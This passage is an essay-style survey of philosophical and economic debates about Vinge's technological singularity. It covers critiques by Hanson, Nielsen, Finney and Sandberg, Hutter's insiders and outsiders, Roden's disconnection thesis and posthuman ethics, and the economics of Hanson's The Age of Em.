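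That condition is demanding. If a posthuman's reason for moving a river took nine hundred years to explain, being able to follow it in principle would not help the people living beside the river. Hanson answers that a group can understand what no single member can. Sullivan had heard people say that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747, yet the company can build and repair one because different people understand different parts. This works well when the parts can be studied separately, but it would help less with an argument that somebody had to hold in mind all at once.

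Even if Hanson and Sullivan are right, they have shown only that we could learn posthuman concepts after somebody had discovered them. Isaac Newton could probably have learned quantum mechanics from a patient teacher, but nobody in 1690 could teach it, so he could not have used it to foresee the transistor. Hanson's argument therefore makes it much less likely that posthumans will be permanently beyond our understanding, but it is less useful to anyone trying to forecast their discoveries now.

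Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though he still intuitively disagreed. He also thought it increasingly plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a person. Such a creature would seem to have extraordinarily good intuition, because it would unconsciously gather and compare vast amounts of information. People already rely on unconscious abilities, for example to recognize faces. We might therefore understand what such a superhuman wanted and decided but have no idea how it reached its decision.

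### What no mind can do

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and asked what makes an event predictable. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. For Nielsen, predicting something meant giving some outcomes a higher probability than others, so we could make progress just by ruling out some outcomes.

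Physics rules out some future technologies. Under Einstein's special theory of relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nielsen thought this was one of several good reasons to believe that nobody will ever send one. He also mentioned that in 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. He argued that even without new physics we can learn a great deal more about what future technologies won't do.

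Nielsen also looked for limits in the theory of computation. A logic circuit is a network of simple switches that turns a set of inputs into an output. A short description can specify an exponentially larger circuit, for example by giving a pattern to repeat, so a few hundred symbols could specify more switches than there are atoms in the observable universe. In the Succinct Circuit Value problem, a computer receives such a description and has to work out the circuit's output. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case of this problem efficiently. Nobody has yet proved the same for quantum computers, although Nielsen said that such a proof exists.

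Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity any goal that a human could state and measure would be attainable. He granted that Nielsen had found good counterexamples. But Bostrom's definition of Unpredictability exempts what we can deduce directly from physics, so a ban on faster-than-light signals is compatible with it. Nielsen called his own examples "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure that we could say much about how politics or economies would develop.

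Physical limits do have some political consequences. A government could not run a colony a hundred light years away as it runs a city, because it would wait at least two hundred years for the answer to any question. We can know this without knowing who governs or what they believe. Such limits rule out some futures, but they still allow a huge number, including excellent and terrible ones.

Nielsen also doubted that superintelligent machines would take control of everything people care about. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman was extremely clever but never ran for president, and that people and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on earth because they mostly need different things. If the machines' aims did not compete with ours, human life might go on much as before and remain about as predictable as it is now. Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria. He suggested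 that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could process information faster, but he feared that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck here with us.

Neither Nielsen nor Vinge mentioned that a being can do great harm without competing with anyone. People don't compete with hedgehogs, but they build roads where hedgehogs walk at night, and cars kill them.

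### What insects know about people

Hal Finney accepted for the sake of argument that we would be like insects to posthumans, but he thought it was too quick to conclude, as most people who make this comparison do, that we could know nothing about them. Insects probably understand nothing, so their failure to understand us in particular tells us very little. Their instincts still contain a kind of model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. Finney proposed asking how well such a model works when applied to people (Finney et al.).

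Finney thought insects' models of people worked reasonably well. Butterflies fly away from large animals, including people, some of whom try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived in our company for thousands of years. None of these insects can predict an election, but their models only need to cover food, shelter and danger. Finney similarly expected us to draw some simple conclusions about what posthumans would do, even if their thoughts were far beyond us.

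Finney separates ignorance of concepts from ignorance of outcomes more clearly than anyone else in the exchange. A cockroach does not need to know what a kitchen is to run from the kitchen light. But this habit evolved over a very long time, during which countless insects with less useful habits died. People would have no such history with posthumans, and could not accept the deaths that learning the same way would involve.

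Instincts also fail when people do something new, and posthumans would presumably do new things often. Many moths steer badly around electric lamps, which did not exist when their instincts evolved, and no insect anticipated DDT. But unlike moths, we can reason about lamps before anyone switches them on. Finney suggested that Hanson's forecasts from the principles of selection and evolution might be an example of such reasoning.

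People also want to know much more than insects do. We might correctly predict that posthumans would leave us enough land and food, and still have no idea whether they would let us govern ourselves.

### A horizon that moves with the observer

By 1998 people had given "singularity" so many meanings that the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg tried to sort them, and he found three. The *Transcension* is a change in which people become something completely different and unknowable, through augmentation or uploading. The *Inflexion Point* is the moment when accelerating progress begins to slow. The *Wall*, or *Prediction Horizon*, is the date after which we can't predict or understand much because things have become too strange.

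These meanings have different consequences for planning. At an inflexion point, change is at its fastest, but anyone who recognized it could expect slower change afterwards. The wall is a limit on our own ability to predict, and somebody with better theories might predict further. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous idea, because people found it so overwhelming that they stopped thinking. Many discussions ended when someone said that we can predict nothing about the world after the singularity, much as some believers end a discussion by saying that something is the will of God. He also thought the idea made people feel helpless, as if their destiny were settled. He was objecting to the idea's effect on people who believe it, which doesn't show that they are wrong.

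Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon is always relative to an observer. People would cross it at many points, and it would keep moving. He thought most people had already reached the singularity, since they had no useful model of the forces changing their civilization. A future with more and cleverer machines would confuse them about as much as the present did. Meanwhile, groups of researchers with better tools might understand the whole system better than anyone had before.

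Michael Lorrey, whose idea of a receding horizon Vinge discussed on the mailing list, took the same idea further. He thought the internet was already superhumanly incomprehensible to some people alive in 1998, which put its users beyond those people's horizon. The users did not feel superhuman, because people regard their own level as the human one. Lorrey expected societies on the same planet, and even within the same nation, to become incomprehensible to one another.

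If Chislenko and Lorrey are right, life beyond the horizon is less alarming than it sounds. A baker who doesn't understand the bond market can still order flour for next week and save for her retirement. But she can do this partly because other people do understand it, and some of them have a duty to protect her savings. In a world run by posthumans, there might be nobody she could trust who understood the system well enough to explain it or notice someone cheating her.

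In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) later worked out what observers on each side of such a horizon would see. He calls software minds that take part in an explosion of computing power *insiders*, and biological humans who watch without speeding up *outsiders*. If the insiders live in a computer whose growing power speeds up their minds and their surroundings equally, they will notice no change, except that the outside world will seem to slow down if they can see it.

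The outsiders could at first record what the insiders did and play it back slowly. If the insiders lived ten times as fast as people, an outsider who watched every moment slowed to human speed would fall nine years behind in a decade. Eventually the outsiders' recording equipment would also be too slow, and they could measure only rough physical quantities such as heat. Hutter thinks they might no longer recognize what they saw as a society. He adds that efficient minds would compress their information to save memory, and that perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. In the extreme case, insiders would notice nothing and outsiders would see only noise, so he wonders whether anyone could say that an intelligence explosion had happened.

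Hutter's argument about noise supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to, because compression might hide insiders' thoughts and conversations from us but leave many of the results visible. Encrypted messages between two banks look like noise to anyone who taps the cable, for example, but a passer-by can still see that one of the banks has closed. Hutter describes a case in which outsiders would clearly see the results. If the insiders gained power by turning more and more matter into computers, they would compete with people for resources and soon have the advantage. People could only flee, and they might not be able to do that for long.

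He also predicts that most insiders will eventually be beings who want more computing power, because in any society with many individuals, those who want more of it will tend to acquire more and to multiply. He allows that a single world government might prevent this. He expects to be in the position of Finney's insects, knowing roughly what the more powerful beings will compete for but unable to follow their thoughts.

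Hutter's distinction between insiders and outsiders shows why Lorrey could believe that nobody would ever reach the singularity, while others expected it to leave them behind. Lorrey was describing insiders, who understand more as the world becomes more complicated. A person who remained biological would be an outsider, and Hutter doubts that brain implants would let her keep up for long. The artificial part of her mind would come to do nearly all the thinking, and she would gradually become an insider. An insider's later understanding also cannot help someone who has to decide beforehand whether to start the process.

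### Vinge's restatement

In his 1993 essay, Vinge described science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future", and elsewhere he had called the world after the singularity "completely unknowable". In his answer to the critics, he reduced his position to two points. The first was that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for a few more years. The second was that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this a mild form of his unknowability claim and thought it still very credible, although his intuition still favoured the strong form.

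He explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics to name a place where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". This is a much weaker claim than saying that no description is possible.

In a message at the start of the open debate, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally. He found the new wording hard to object to and turned to speed. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might be almost unimaginable in a billion years. But Vinge expected such a change within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson thought he hadn't supported this with adequate analysis. When Vinge repeated his two points on the list, Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". He complained that the singularity now seemed to mean only that big changes would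 come when we got superhumans.

This was a little unfair, because the word "qualitatively" adds something. People have found some past advances much harder to grasp than others. A villager of 1700 could have understood a railway in a few minutes if told it was a row of carts pulled by a machine. He would have needed to learn what software was before he could understand a software patent. Vinge expected the next advances to be harder still, and to differ from earlier ones in kind. But he offered no way to measure this, and he still based his expectation largely on the comparison with animals that Hanson had criticised.

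Vinge used that comparison again when he explained why he would not replace "singularity" with "horizon". He wrote that people had crossed technological horizons before and had adapted because the human mind is flexible. But he thought the coming change would probably be as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or a human and a goldfish. If the comparison with animals is sound, it is a reason to expect unaugmented people to understand less.

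Vinge's other main reason was that a traveller who crossed this horizon might not remain the same person. This idea came partly from the computer systems that engineers were then designing, whose processes constantly started, stopped, split and moved between machines. If such processes became as capable as people, Vinge thought, it would be hard to describe what happened as "us" moving along to better things. This objection is about identity, so it would hold even if we could predict everything the new minds would do. Vinge did see one advantage in the word he rejected, since it implied that change would continue.

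Vinge had never treated the future as completely unknowable. He ranked several scenarios by likelihood, and the second most likely was that no singularity would happen at all. For a 1996 science-fiction convention, he had written a short essay about posthumans who might merge, divide and learn from one another, much as bacteria exchange genes, so that the losers in a competition would not have to die. He attached the essay to his reply as one "possible flavor of unknowability", and added a joking *sic*.

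Vinge also used his scenarios to decide what signs to watch for. If engineers never learned to manage very large programs, much more powerful hardware would bring only small improvements, and there would be no singularity. He thought a move from deterministic software engineering to methods that resembled biology would be a good sign that engineers were avoiding this failure. In that case, the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming line by line, took over much of AI research from about 2012, roughly when Vinge had suggested. His forecast was about the approach to superhuman intelligence, which people can predict even if they know nothing about what follows.

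People who accept the restated claim can still plan, with wider margins for error. An investor who thinks next year's prices will be harder to guess than last year's can spread her money more widely and keep some in cash. If she thought nobody could know anything about next year, she would have no reason to prefer cash to lottery tickets.

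## Roden's argument that posthumans can be judged only once they exist

The philosopher David Roden takes seriously Vinge's suggestion that posthumans might be too different from us to fit our ideas of good and evil, and he asks what people should do about it now. His position, *speculative posthumanism*, holds that descendants of present humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher distinguishes this position from transhumanism, which is a view about how people should use technology. Roden claims only that posthumans are possible. They might be better than us, worse, or impossible to compare with us.

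### A duty that may be impossible to carry out

Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, describes a dilemma he calls the "posthuman impasse". Our technology may one day produce posthumans, and the results could be wonderful or include the rapid extinction of humanity. We therefore have a duty to work out which results would be good, so that we can aim for those or at least avoid the worst. Roden calls this *accounting* for posthumans. But posthumans might be so alien that we could not tell whether their lives were worth living. The alternative is to *discount* them and consider only how technology affects humans and their modestly enhanced relatives. Roden thinks this would be irresponsible, because our actions would have helped to produce the posthumans.

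Roden takes an example from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade with one another too fast for any conscious person to keep up, and pulverize inhabited planets to put their matter to more "productive" use. Stross can decide that this is dreadful because he is the author, but people who met real posthumans would have to judge for themselves. Roden also imagines a mind that does not experience itself as a subject that lasts through time. Liberal ethics values a person's ability to form her own idea of a good life and pursue it. This standard is hard to apply to a mind that has no sense of having a life.

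Judging what posthumans would do to us doesn't require judging how good their lives would be, so the dilemma is less complete than it looks. For example, we could object to Stross's agents demolishing the earth without knowing what their existence was like. Roden warns that we can't assume a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than one with humans but no posthumans. This is a fair warning about the value of whole worlds, but most people also want to know whether they and their children would survive.

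### The wide human and how to leave it

Roden wants to define posthumans without first finding an essence that all humans share. Like Hull, he regards a species as one large individual with parts, and he applies the same idea to technology. The *wide human* is the system of people and the languages, tools, cities and institutions that depend on them. People depend on these things too. An airport would close without its staff, and nobody could do long division without numerals that other people invented. Anything belongs to the wide human as long as it needs this system to function and contributes to it. People, toothbrushes and pet pigs are therefore all wide humans.

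A *wide descendant* is anything that a technical process produces from part of the wide human system or from an earlier wide descendant. Examples include genetically engineered children, uploads and artificial intelligences. On Roden's *disconnection thesis*, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if it has stopped belonging to the wide human system through technical alteration, or is a wide descendant of something that has.

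Suppose a company sends robots to mine an asteroid. At first they need instructions and spare parts from Earth, so they belong to the wide human just as a drill does. Engineers then alter them so that they can smelt metal, build their own replacements and choose their own tasks. The supply ships stop coming, and the robots keep working for their own purposes. They are now posthuman, even if they are far less intelligent than humans.

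A machine in a data centre might outthink every living scientist but still run on chips that people make and electricity that people supply. It might be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but it is not posthuman by Roden's, because it would stop working if people stopped looking after it. Bostrom's healthy four-hundred-year-old woman is not posthuman in Roden's sense either if she still buys her groceries in a shop. A pet pig that escapes and lives wild also does not count, because no technical alteration made it independent.

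Roden's favourite example, from *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (Roden, 2010), is an imagined group of people who share a virtual workspace and exchange thoughts as images instead of sentences. The images vary continuously, and even the smallest variation carries meaning. If these people gave up language, they might also lose the kind of belief that a sentence can express, such as the belief that Lima is the capital of Peru. Neither they nor we could then take part in the other's society, and the two groups might grow more different over many lifetimes. Agar had proposed drawing the line between humans and posthumans where enhanced and ordinary people could no longer interbreed. Roden objects that laboratories can move genes between species and that machines do not breed.

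Some humanities scholars, who call themselves *critical posthumanists*, doubt that there is a line between human and posthuman to cross. Katherine Hayles argues that technology has shaped human beings for as long as they have existed. The philosopher Andy Clark concludes that we should stop believing in a posthuman future, since connecting ourselves to smarter devices would only continue a very old practice. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, likewise calls it "rather facile" to think that we used to be humans and are now becoming posthumans. Roden accepts that people and tools have always gone together, but denies that they must always stay together.

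Rick Searle raises a different difficulty in *The King of Weird Futures* (2015), a review on his blog Utopia or Dystopia. Animals on the Galápagos Islands diverged from their mainland relatives because the sea kept them apart, whereas technology now spreads around the world almost at once. Searle therefore expects the most radical changes to come from inside the wide human, which has far more resources than any breakaway group. In a comment on the review, Roden expressed some sympathy with this criticism. Changes from inside could be extreme without producing posthumans as Roden defines them. If everyone on earth merged with all their machines into a single mind, nobody would be living anything like a human life, but there would be no posthumans because nothing would have left the wide human.

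### Why nobody could see it coming

The disconnection thesis does not specify how a posthuman would come about or what it would be like. Many technologies with little in common might produce one, and Roden thinks the only sure way to show that a technology is feasible is to build a working prototype. He infers that a disconnection would be *diachronically emergent*. The philosopher Paul Humphreys uses this term for the outcome of a process over time that people can discover only by letting the process run, because they cannot infer it from the starting state.

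The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows how this can happen even in a very simple world. The game is a grid of squares that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. One starting pattern of only five squares keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles. Anyone who knows the rules and the pattern has all the information needed to work out that number, but people discovered it by running the game. They can still work out some things beforehand. For example, nothing more than a hundred squares from the pattern can have changed after a hundred steps, because influence spreads by at most one square per step.

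Roden concludes that nobody could predict the "morally salient characteristics and effects" of a disconnection. To support this, he would have to show that what matters morally can be found only by running the process, as with the number 1,103, since some facts, such as the limit on how far influence can spread, can be worked out beforehand. Some of what matters probably is unpredictable in this way, such as whether the new beings would feel anything we would recognize as pleasure. But if they needed the same land and energy as we do, we could expect conflict before they existed.

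His premise about prototypes is also too strict. American physicists trusted their calculations for the uranium bomb so much that nobody tested the complete weapon before it was dropped on Hiroshima. But they had a good theory of nuclear fission, and nobody has an equally good theory of minds, so Roden's conclusion is more plausible for new kinds of mind than for new technologies in general. *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, an abstract of the 2013 chapter, suggests that simulation may not offer a safe preview, because any simulation good enough for the purpose might itself set off a singularity.

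In the kind of emergence Humphreys describes, people cannot predict a process's result until they have seen it happen once. After that, they can predict that similar causes will produce it again. Roden takes this as grounds for hope that people could study posthumans after the first disconnection. But he also says that unrelated technologies might cause disconnections, in which case studying the first posthumans might teach us little about the second.

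### Strange but not beyond all understanding

Roden thinks we cannot predict posthumans, but he denies that they would be uninterpretable in principle. If some being were permanently beyond human understanding, he argues, the inability to understand it would be part of the essence of human thought. He rejects such essences, so he concludes that we have no grounds for calling any posthuman permanently beyond us.

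This does not follow, because a limit on human understanding need not be part of a human essence. Our muscles and bones keep us from running at sixty miles an hour, and our brains might limit our understanding in the same ordinary way. Roden replies that we can change such limits. People already think with the help of notebooks and computers, and future devices might connect them to minds they can't now follow. He regards only the laws of nature as permanent limits. So when he says that "we" could understand posthumans, he includes people whom technology has greatly altered. He admits that an unaltered person might never understand them.

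The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if that type of mind cannot form the concepts needed to grasp the property. He thinks human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. The explanation would involve nothing supernatural, and another kind of mind might find it easy, but humans could no more grasp it than a dog could grasp what an electron is. If McGinn is right about consciousness, there may be posthuman thoughts that no human could have.

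Accepting this requires believing that humans have a fixed set of ways of forming concepts, and that no notation, instrument or teacher could add to it. History gives some reason to doubt that. Nobody can picture an eleven-dimensional space, but mathematicians routinely use algebra to work with such spaces. Philosophers' long failure to explain consciousness is weak evidence of closure, since they might have failed so far even if the problem could be solved in another three centuries. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals. Transcendental Naturalism and the Future of Philosophy*, finds McGinn's three main arguments inconclusive. She adds that the mind could consist of separate modules, as he supposes, without being closed to any of these questions.

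McGinn and Roden could both be right, because cognitive closure limits what a particular type of mind can understand, and technology might turn one type of mind into another. Roden would then have to accept that we could understand some posthumans only by ceasing to have human minds.

Donald Davidson argued almost the opposite of McGinn. His essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* links a conceptual scheme (a set of concepts for making sense of the world) with language, and says that speakers share a scheme if one can translate what the other says. According to *Conceptual schemes* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then argues that it is hard to make sense of a total failure of translation, and that nobody could ever be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. To interpret a stranger, you have to assume she believes much of what you would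 believe in her place. If she says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, you suppose she has noticed the rain. If no such assumption ever worked, you would have no reason to think her noises were a language.

A problem with this argument is that it makes having concepts depend on what an interpreter could recognize. Timothy Williamson objects with the example of superintelligent Martians whose language humans mostly cannot understand. He thinks that if every language had to be translatable, truth would depend on human abilities. Mantykoski (2006) defends Davidson against this example in *Untranslatable Languages*. But we could have good evidence that such Martians were talking if, for example, one saw where we hid a box and made noises into a radio, and another, a mile away, then walked straight to it. Davidson could reply that we have now begun to translate, since we know that the message gave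 the location of the box. That is true, but we might never be able to translate much more.

*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) disputes another step in Davidson's argument, arguing that he equivocates and that alternative conceptual schemes could exist even without untranslatable languages. Roden replies that Davidson shows at most that somebody, not necessarily us, could interpret posthumans.

The physicist David Deutsch is the most optimistic of the three. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain. Like Sullivan, he compares minds to general-purpose computers, which differ in speed and memory but not in kind. If another mind is faster or can hold more at once, people can make up the difference with computers. He regards the belief that some things would still be beyond our understanding as no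 better than belief in the supernatural. Hanson similarly argues that almost anything can be explained to a mind capable of abstraction.

Deutsch has to assume that what is true of computation is true of understanding. Bostrom's example casts doubt on this, because a person with scrap paper can carry out any computation but might not understand the result. Deutsch can answer that understanding is itself a computation, which a person could perform with enough extra memory and speed. But if the extra machinery performed most of that computation, it would be unclear whether the person now understood or had become part of something that did. Deutsch's position would then be close to Roden's view that people may have to change to understand. An explanation might also not help with Roden's worry about values, because someone can understand how a bat uses echoes without knowing what it is like to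 be a bat.

If Deutsch is right, people do not need to become posthuman to understand posthumans, and Roden's impasse is only temporary. But Deutsch also holds that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, so he could agree with Roden that posthumans will surprise us.

### Agents we might not recognize

In his book *Posthuman Life* (2014), Roden adds the requirement that posthumans be *agents*, since otherwise a ruin or a discarded phone might count as posthuman once it had lost its human use. An agent needs only *functional autonomy*, the capacity to use the world to keep itself going while becoming useful to other things. Functional autonomy comes in degrees, and a person can lose some through arthritis or gain some by learning a skill. The mining robots would qualify as agents without having any conception of right and wrong.

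In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, Roden explains how his position puts him at odds with philosophers who expect all agents to resemble us in important ways. For example, Daryl Wennemann thinks that an agent must be able to justify its actions to a community by giving reasons, so even a robot with a very strange body would be a social being. Roden calls this view *bounded* posthumanism. His own *unbounded* version leaves the nature of posthuman agents to be learned from experience.

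Roden supports this argument by criticizing Davidson and others who connect thought with interpretation. If a creature's behaviour has meaning because a competent interpreter could find meaning in it, we still need to know who the interpreter is and what makes it competent. This is a good objection to Davidson, but it also weakens Roden's earlier claim that posthumans would be interpretable in principle, because that claim has very little content until he says who would interpret them.

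*Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) goes further with an imaginary agent that can alter its own body as finely as it likes without losing the ability to make more changes. Roden calls this agent *hyperplastic*. Suppose that mental states depend on physical states but nobody can infer one from the other. A hyperplastic agent about to alter itself could not then predict what it would believe or want afterwards. Roden concludes that it would have no use for the ideas of belief and desire, and that we could not interpret it in those terms.

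The conclusion doesn't follow. The agent could alter itself, notice what it now wanted, and remember the result, as people learn what coffee does to them without knowing any brain chemistry. Even if the concept of desire were useless to the agent, it might be useful to us. A chess program has no concept of wanting, but a player who thinks "it wants my queen" often predicts its next move. Roden says that strongly hyperplastic agents may be impossible in a world like ours, and he offers the example as a warning against parochial ideas of agency, not as a proof. The example is hard to reconcile with his confidence in 2013 that "Posthuman Studies" might one day be a viable field of research.

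By 2018 he also accepted that his thesis gives no criteria for telling when a disconnection has happened. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists later work including the books *Snuff Memories* (2021) and *Xenoerotics* (2023) and a 2023 talk, "The End of Agency".

### Making posthumans in order to judge them

Roden argues that if we have a duty to assess posthumans and can do so only once they exist, then we have an interest in making them or becoming posthuman ourselves. In 2010 he put this mildly, saying that judgment becomes possible when we are "already engaged in becoming just a little posthuman". He is bolder in the abstract of the 2013 chapter, where he writes of "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration" and recommends becoming posthuman over watching others do so, because those who change may be able to shape what they become.

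But the reason for assessing posthumans was to bring about good outcomes and avoid bad ones. If people can assess an outcome only by causing it, they can't avoid it if it turns out to be bad. Similarly, wanting to know how deadly a new virus is doesn't give a public health officer a reason to release it in a city.

Roden's best reply is that disconnection may come by degrees. Some people might learn to think in images while keeping the ability to talk, and they could tell the rest of us what it was like. If the results were bad, everyone else could refuse to follow. This would be a sensible experiment if the early steps were reversible and resembled the later ones, but we have little assurance of either if nobody can infer the outcome from the beginning. Any enthusiasm in the volunteers' reports might also be a product of the change, as with Paul's vampires.

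Roden considers the objection that we should take precautions instead. The *precautionary principle* places the burden of proof on people who want to do something that might cause widespread harm. Since nobody can show in advance that a disconnection would go well, the principle seems to forbid it. He replies that a version strict enough to forbid every uncertain risk would forbid almost any decision about technology, including the decision to give one up. A reasonable version must require some evidence of danger, and he thinks this evidence will not appear until a technology is close to producing posthumans. For example, nobody in the nineteenth century could have foreseen that programming languages would grow out of Gottlob Frege and George Boole's work on formal logic. Roden concludes that we have to put ourselves in a position to see the danger, and that trying to create posthumans is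 therefore compatible with reasonable precaution.

Roden is right about the strict version, but his answer to the moderate one proves less than he needs. People could develop a technology until its dangers became visible and then stop. He claims in the abstract that precaution makes sense only when we know the worst case, and that here we don't. Yet in the chapter he mentions the rapid extinction of all humans, which is bad enough to justify taking care even if we don't know whether anything could be worse.

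In his review of *Posthuman Life* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Kasper Raus highlights Roden's account of technology as a process that nobody controls, in which each technique speeds up the development of others in unexpected places. On this view, we might not recognize that a technology was leading to posthumans until it had already done so. Raus considers this a serious problem for precaution. It is equally a problem for Roden's proposal, since people who can't identify the technologies that lead to posthumans can't deliberately use them to create posthumans. Raus also complains that Roden says too little about the difference between an agent and a *moral* agent. A being might deliberate better than any human and still lack the emotions and motives that lead people to treat one another well.

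Searle objects that speculative posthumanism offers no guidance on reducing the risk of extinction, which would end any posthuman future along with the human one. He also thinks we should use what our own history has taught us about unnecessary suffering, and that any posthumans we create should therefore suffer less than we do. He worries that armies and competing companies will build them first, because they have the most money to spend. Engineers could not apply his rule to a mind whose suffering they could not detect. But if one of two designs showed clear signs of distress, they would have a reason to build the other, however little else they knew about it.

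## Hanson's attempt to describe a society of copied minds

Roden thinks that people can judge posthumans only once some exist. Robin Hanson, who had already disputed Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable, tried to describe a posthuman society in advance in *The Age of Em* (2016). The book is about *ems*, his word for uploaded human minds. To make an em, engineers would scan one person's brain finely enough to record every neuron and its connections. They would then run a model of how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. If the scan and the model were good enough, the em would behave as that person would have, remembering her childhood and knowing how to do her job.

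Hanson assumes that ems will arrive within about a century, before any other machine that can do most human work. He doesn't ask whether an em would be conscious, or whether it would be the same person as the original. He adds this one technology to the world and applies standard results from economics, physics, sociology and other fields. Social science research on how people work, make friends and quarrel applies to ems only because they have human minds. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, called the result "hard social science fiction" on Econlib.

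The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), quotes Hanson's estimate that his analysis will be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and in at least 10 per cent overall. If the analysis is useful only when those assumptions hold, Hanson was giving them roughly a one in three chance of being right.

### From cheap copies to low wages

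Suppose a human tax lawyer earns 100 dollars an hour, and an em who does the same work uses one dollar's worth of computing power, electricity and cooling an hour. Anyone with a good em lawyer can make a large profit by copying it. Each new copy lowers the price of legal advice a little, but copying remains profitable until an hour of advice costs about a dollar. Hanson concludes that most ems would earn barely enough to pay for the hardware they run on. Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about human births, but human populations grow more slowly because parents need about twenty years to raise a worker.

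The argument depends on competition. If every em lawyer were a copy of the same woman and she controlled all the copies, she could limit their number and keep her wage at fifty dollars. But two rival groups of copies would each gain by undercutting the other. Governments could also limit copying, but Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that cheap machine workers would be so valuable that only harsh worldwide enforcement could prevent a black market.

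There would soon be trillions of ems, but most would descend from a small number of exceptionally productive people, because employers would copy only the best workers. The copies of one person form a *clan*, which might have billions of members and act as a family, a bank and a political party. To save on rest, a hospital could let a surgeon sleep for one night, then start a fresh copy of her every morning and delete it when it got tired. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes Hanson's *spurs*, copies that exist for perhaps two hours of their own time, finish one task and end. Hanson expects many ems to think of this as forgetting an afternoon, and employers would not copy those who thought of it as death.

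An em on more hardware can think faster, and Hanson estimates that a typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed. An hour's flight would feel like six weeks, so ems would rarely travel. Even at the speed of light, a signal crossing a city thirty kilometres wide, which takes a tenth of a millisecond, would seem to take a tenth of a second, and a message from London to New York about twenty seconds. Ems who work together would therefore want to live close together, and Hanson expects them to crowd into a few enormous cities full of computers and cooling pipes. Those who needed bodies might have robot ones a few millimetres tall, because a small body can move fast enough to suit a fast mind. Ems at very different speeds could hardly hold a conversation, and Hanson expects speed to become a mark of class.

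Families would change because an economy that can copy adults needs very few children. Some ems might have their sexual desire reduced to save time, though Hanson expects love and lasting couples to survive. If ten thousand copies of one man had already married copies of one woman, the next such couple could look up how those marriages went.

Human wages would probably fall too, because ems could do nearly all the tasks that machines have left to people. Machines have so far mostly raised wages, by taking over some tasks and making the rest more valuable. Car factories, for example, lowered saddle makers' pay but raised designers' pay. People would begin the era owning all the land and companies, though, and Hanson hopes they would live as rich pensioners. If the economy doubled every month and a person's savings grew as fast, a thousand dollars would become four million in a year. He warns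 that those without savings, charity or government support would probably starve.

### Three growth modes and a fourth

Hanson's monthly doubling comes partly from a theory of economic history that he developed long before the book. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides human history into three periods, or modes, in which world output doubled at a roughly steady rate. For most of that time, people lived near subsistence, so he can estimate output from population. He adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. The version he revised in 2000 gives these doubling times:

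| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these factors, its doubling time would be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. This comes from dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by each factor. The actual economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, which he said was because the change from farming to industry was not yet complete.

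Hanson's article for IEEE Spectrum uses rounder figures. Output doubled every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 under farming and every 15 under industry, so growth sped up by about 250 times and then by 60. He writes that another such jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. A 250-fold jump from 15 years would give about three weeks, but a 60-fold jump would give three months, which is outside his range.

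Only two of these speed-ups, to farming and to industry, took place within human economic history. The jump from brains to hunting is measured by comparing the size of animals' heads with the number of people alive, which are different quantities. Two cases are little evidence for the size of a third, and they can't show that there will be a third. Hanson says it may be unreasonable to expect an infinite series of faster modes, and that growth might instead be near its limits.

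The result also depends on how he joins the modes together. The 6.3-year figure comes from a formula that lets each change be sudden or gradual. A simpler formula that just adds up the modes fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. It needs an extra mode between farming and industry, and it gives a next doubling time of 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) had given a similarly wide range, from one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

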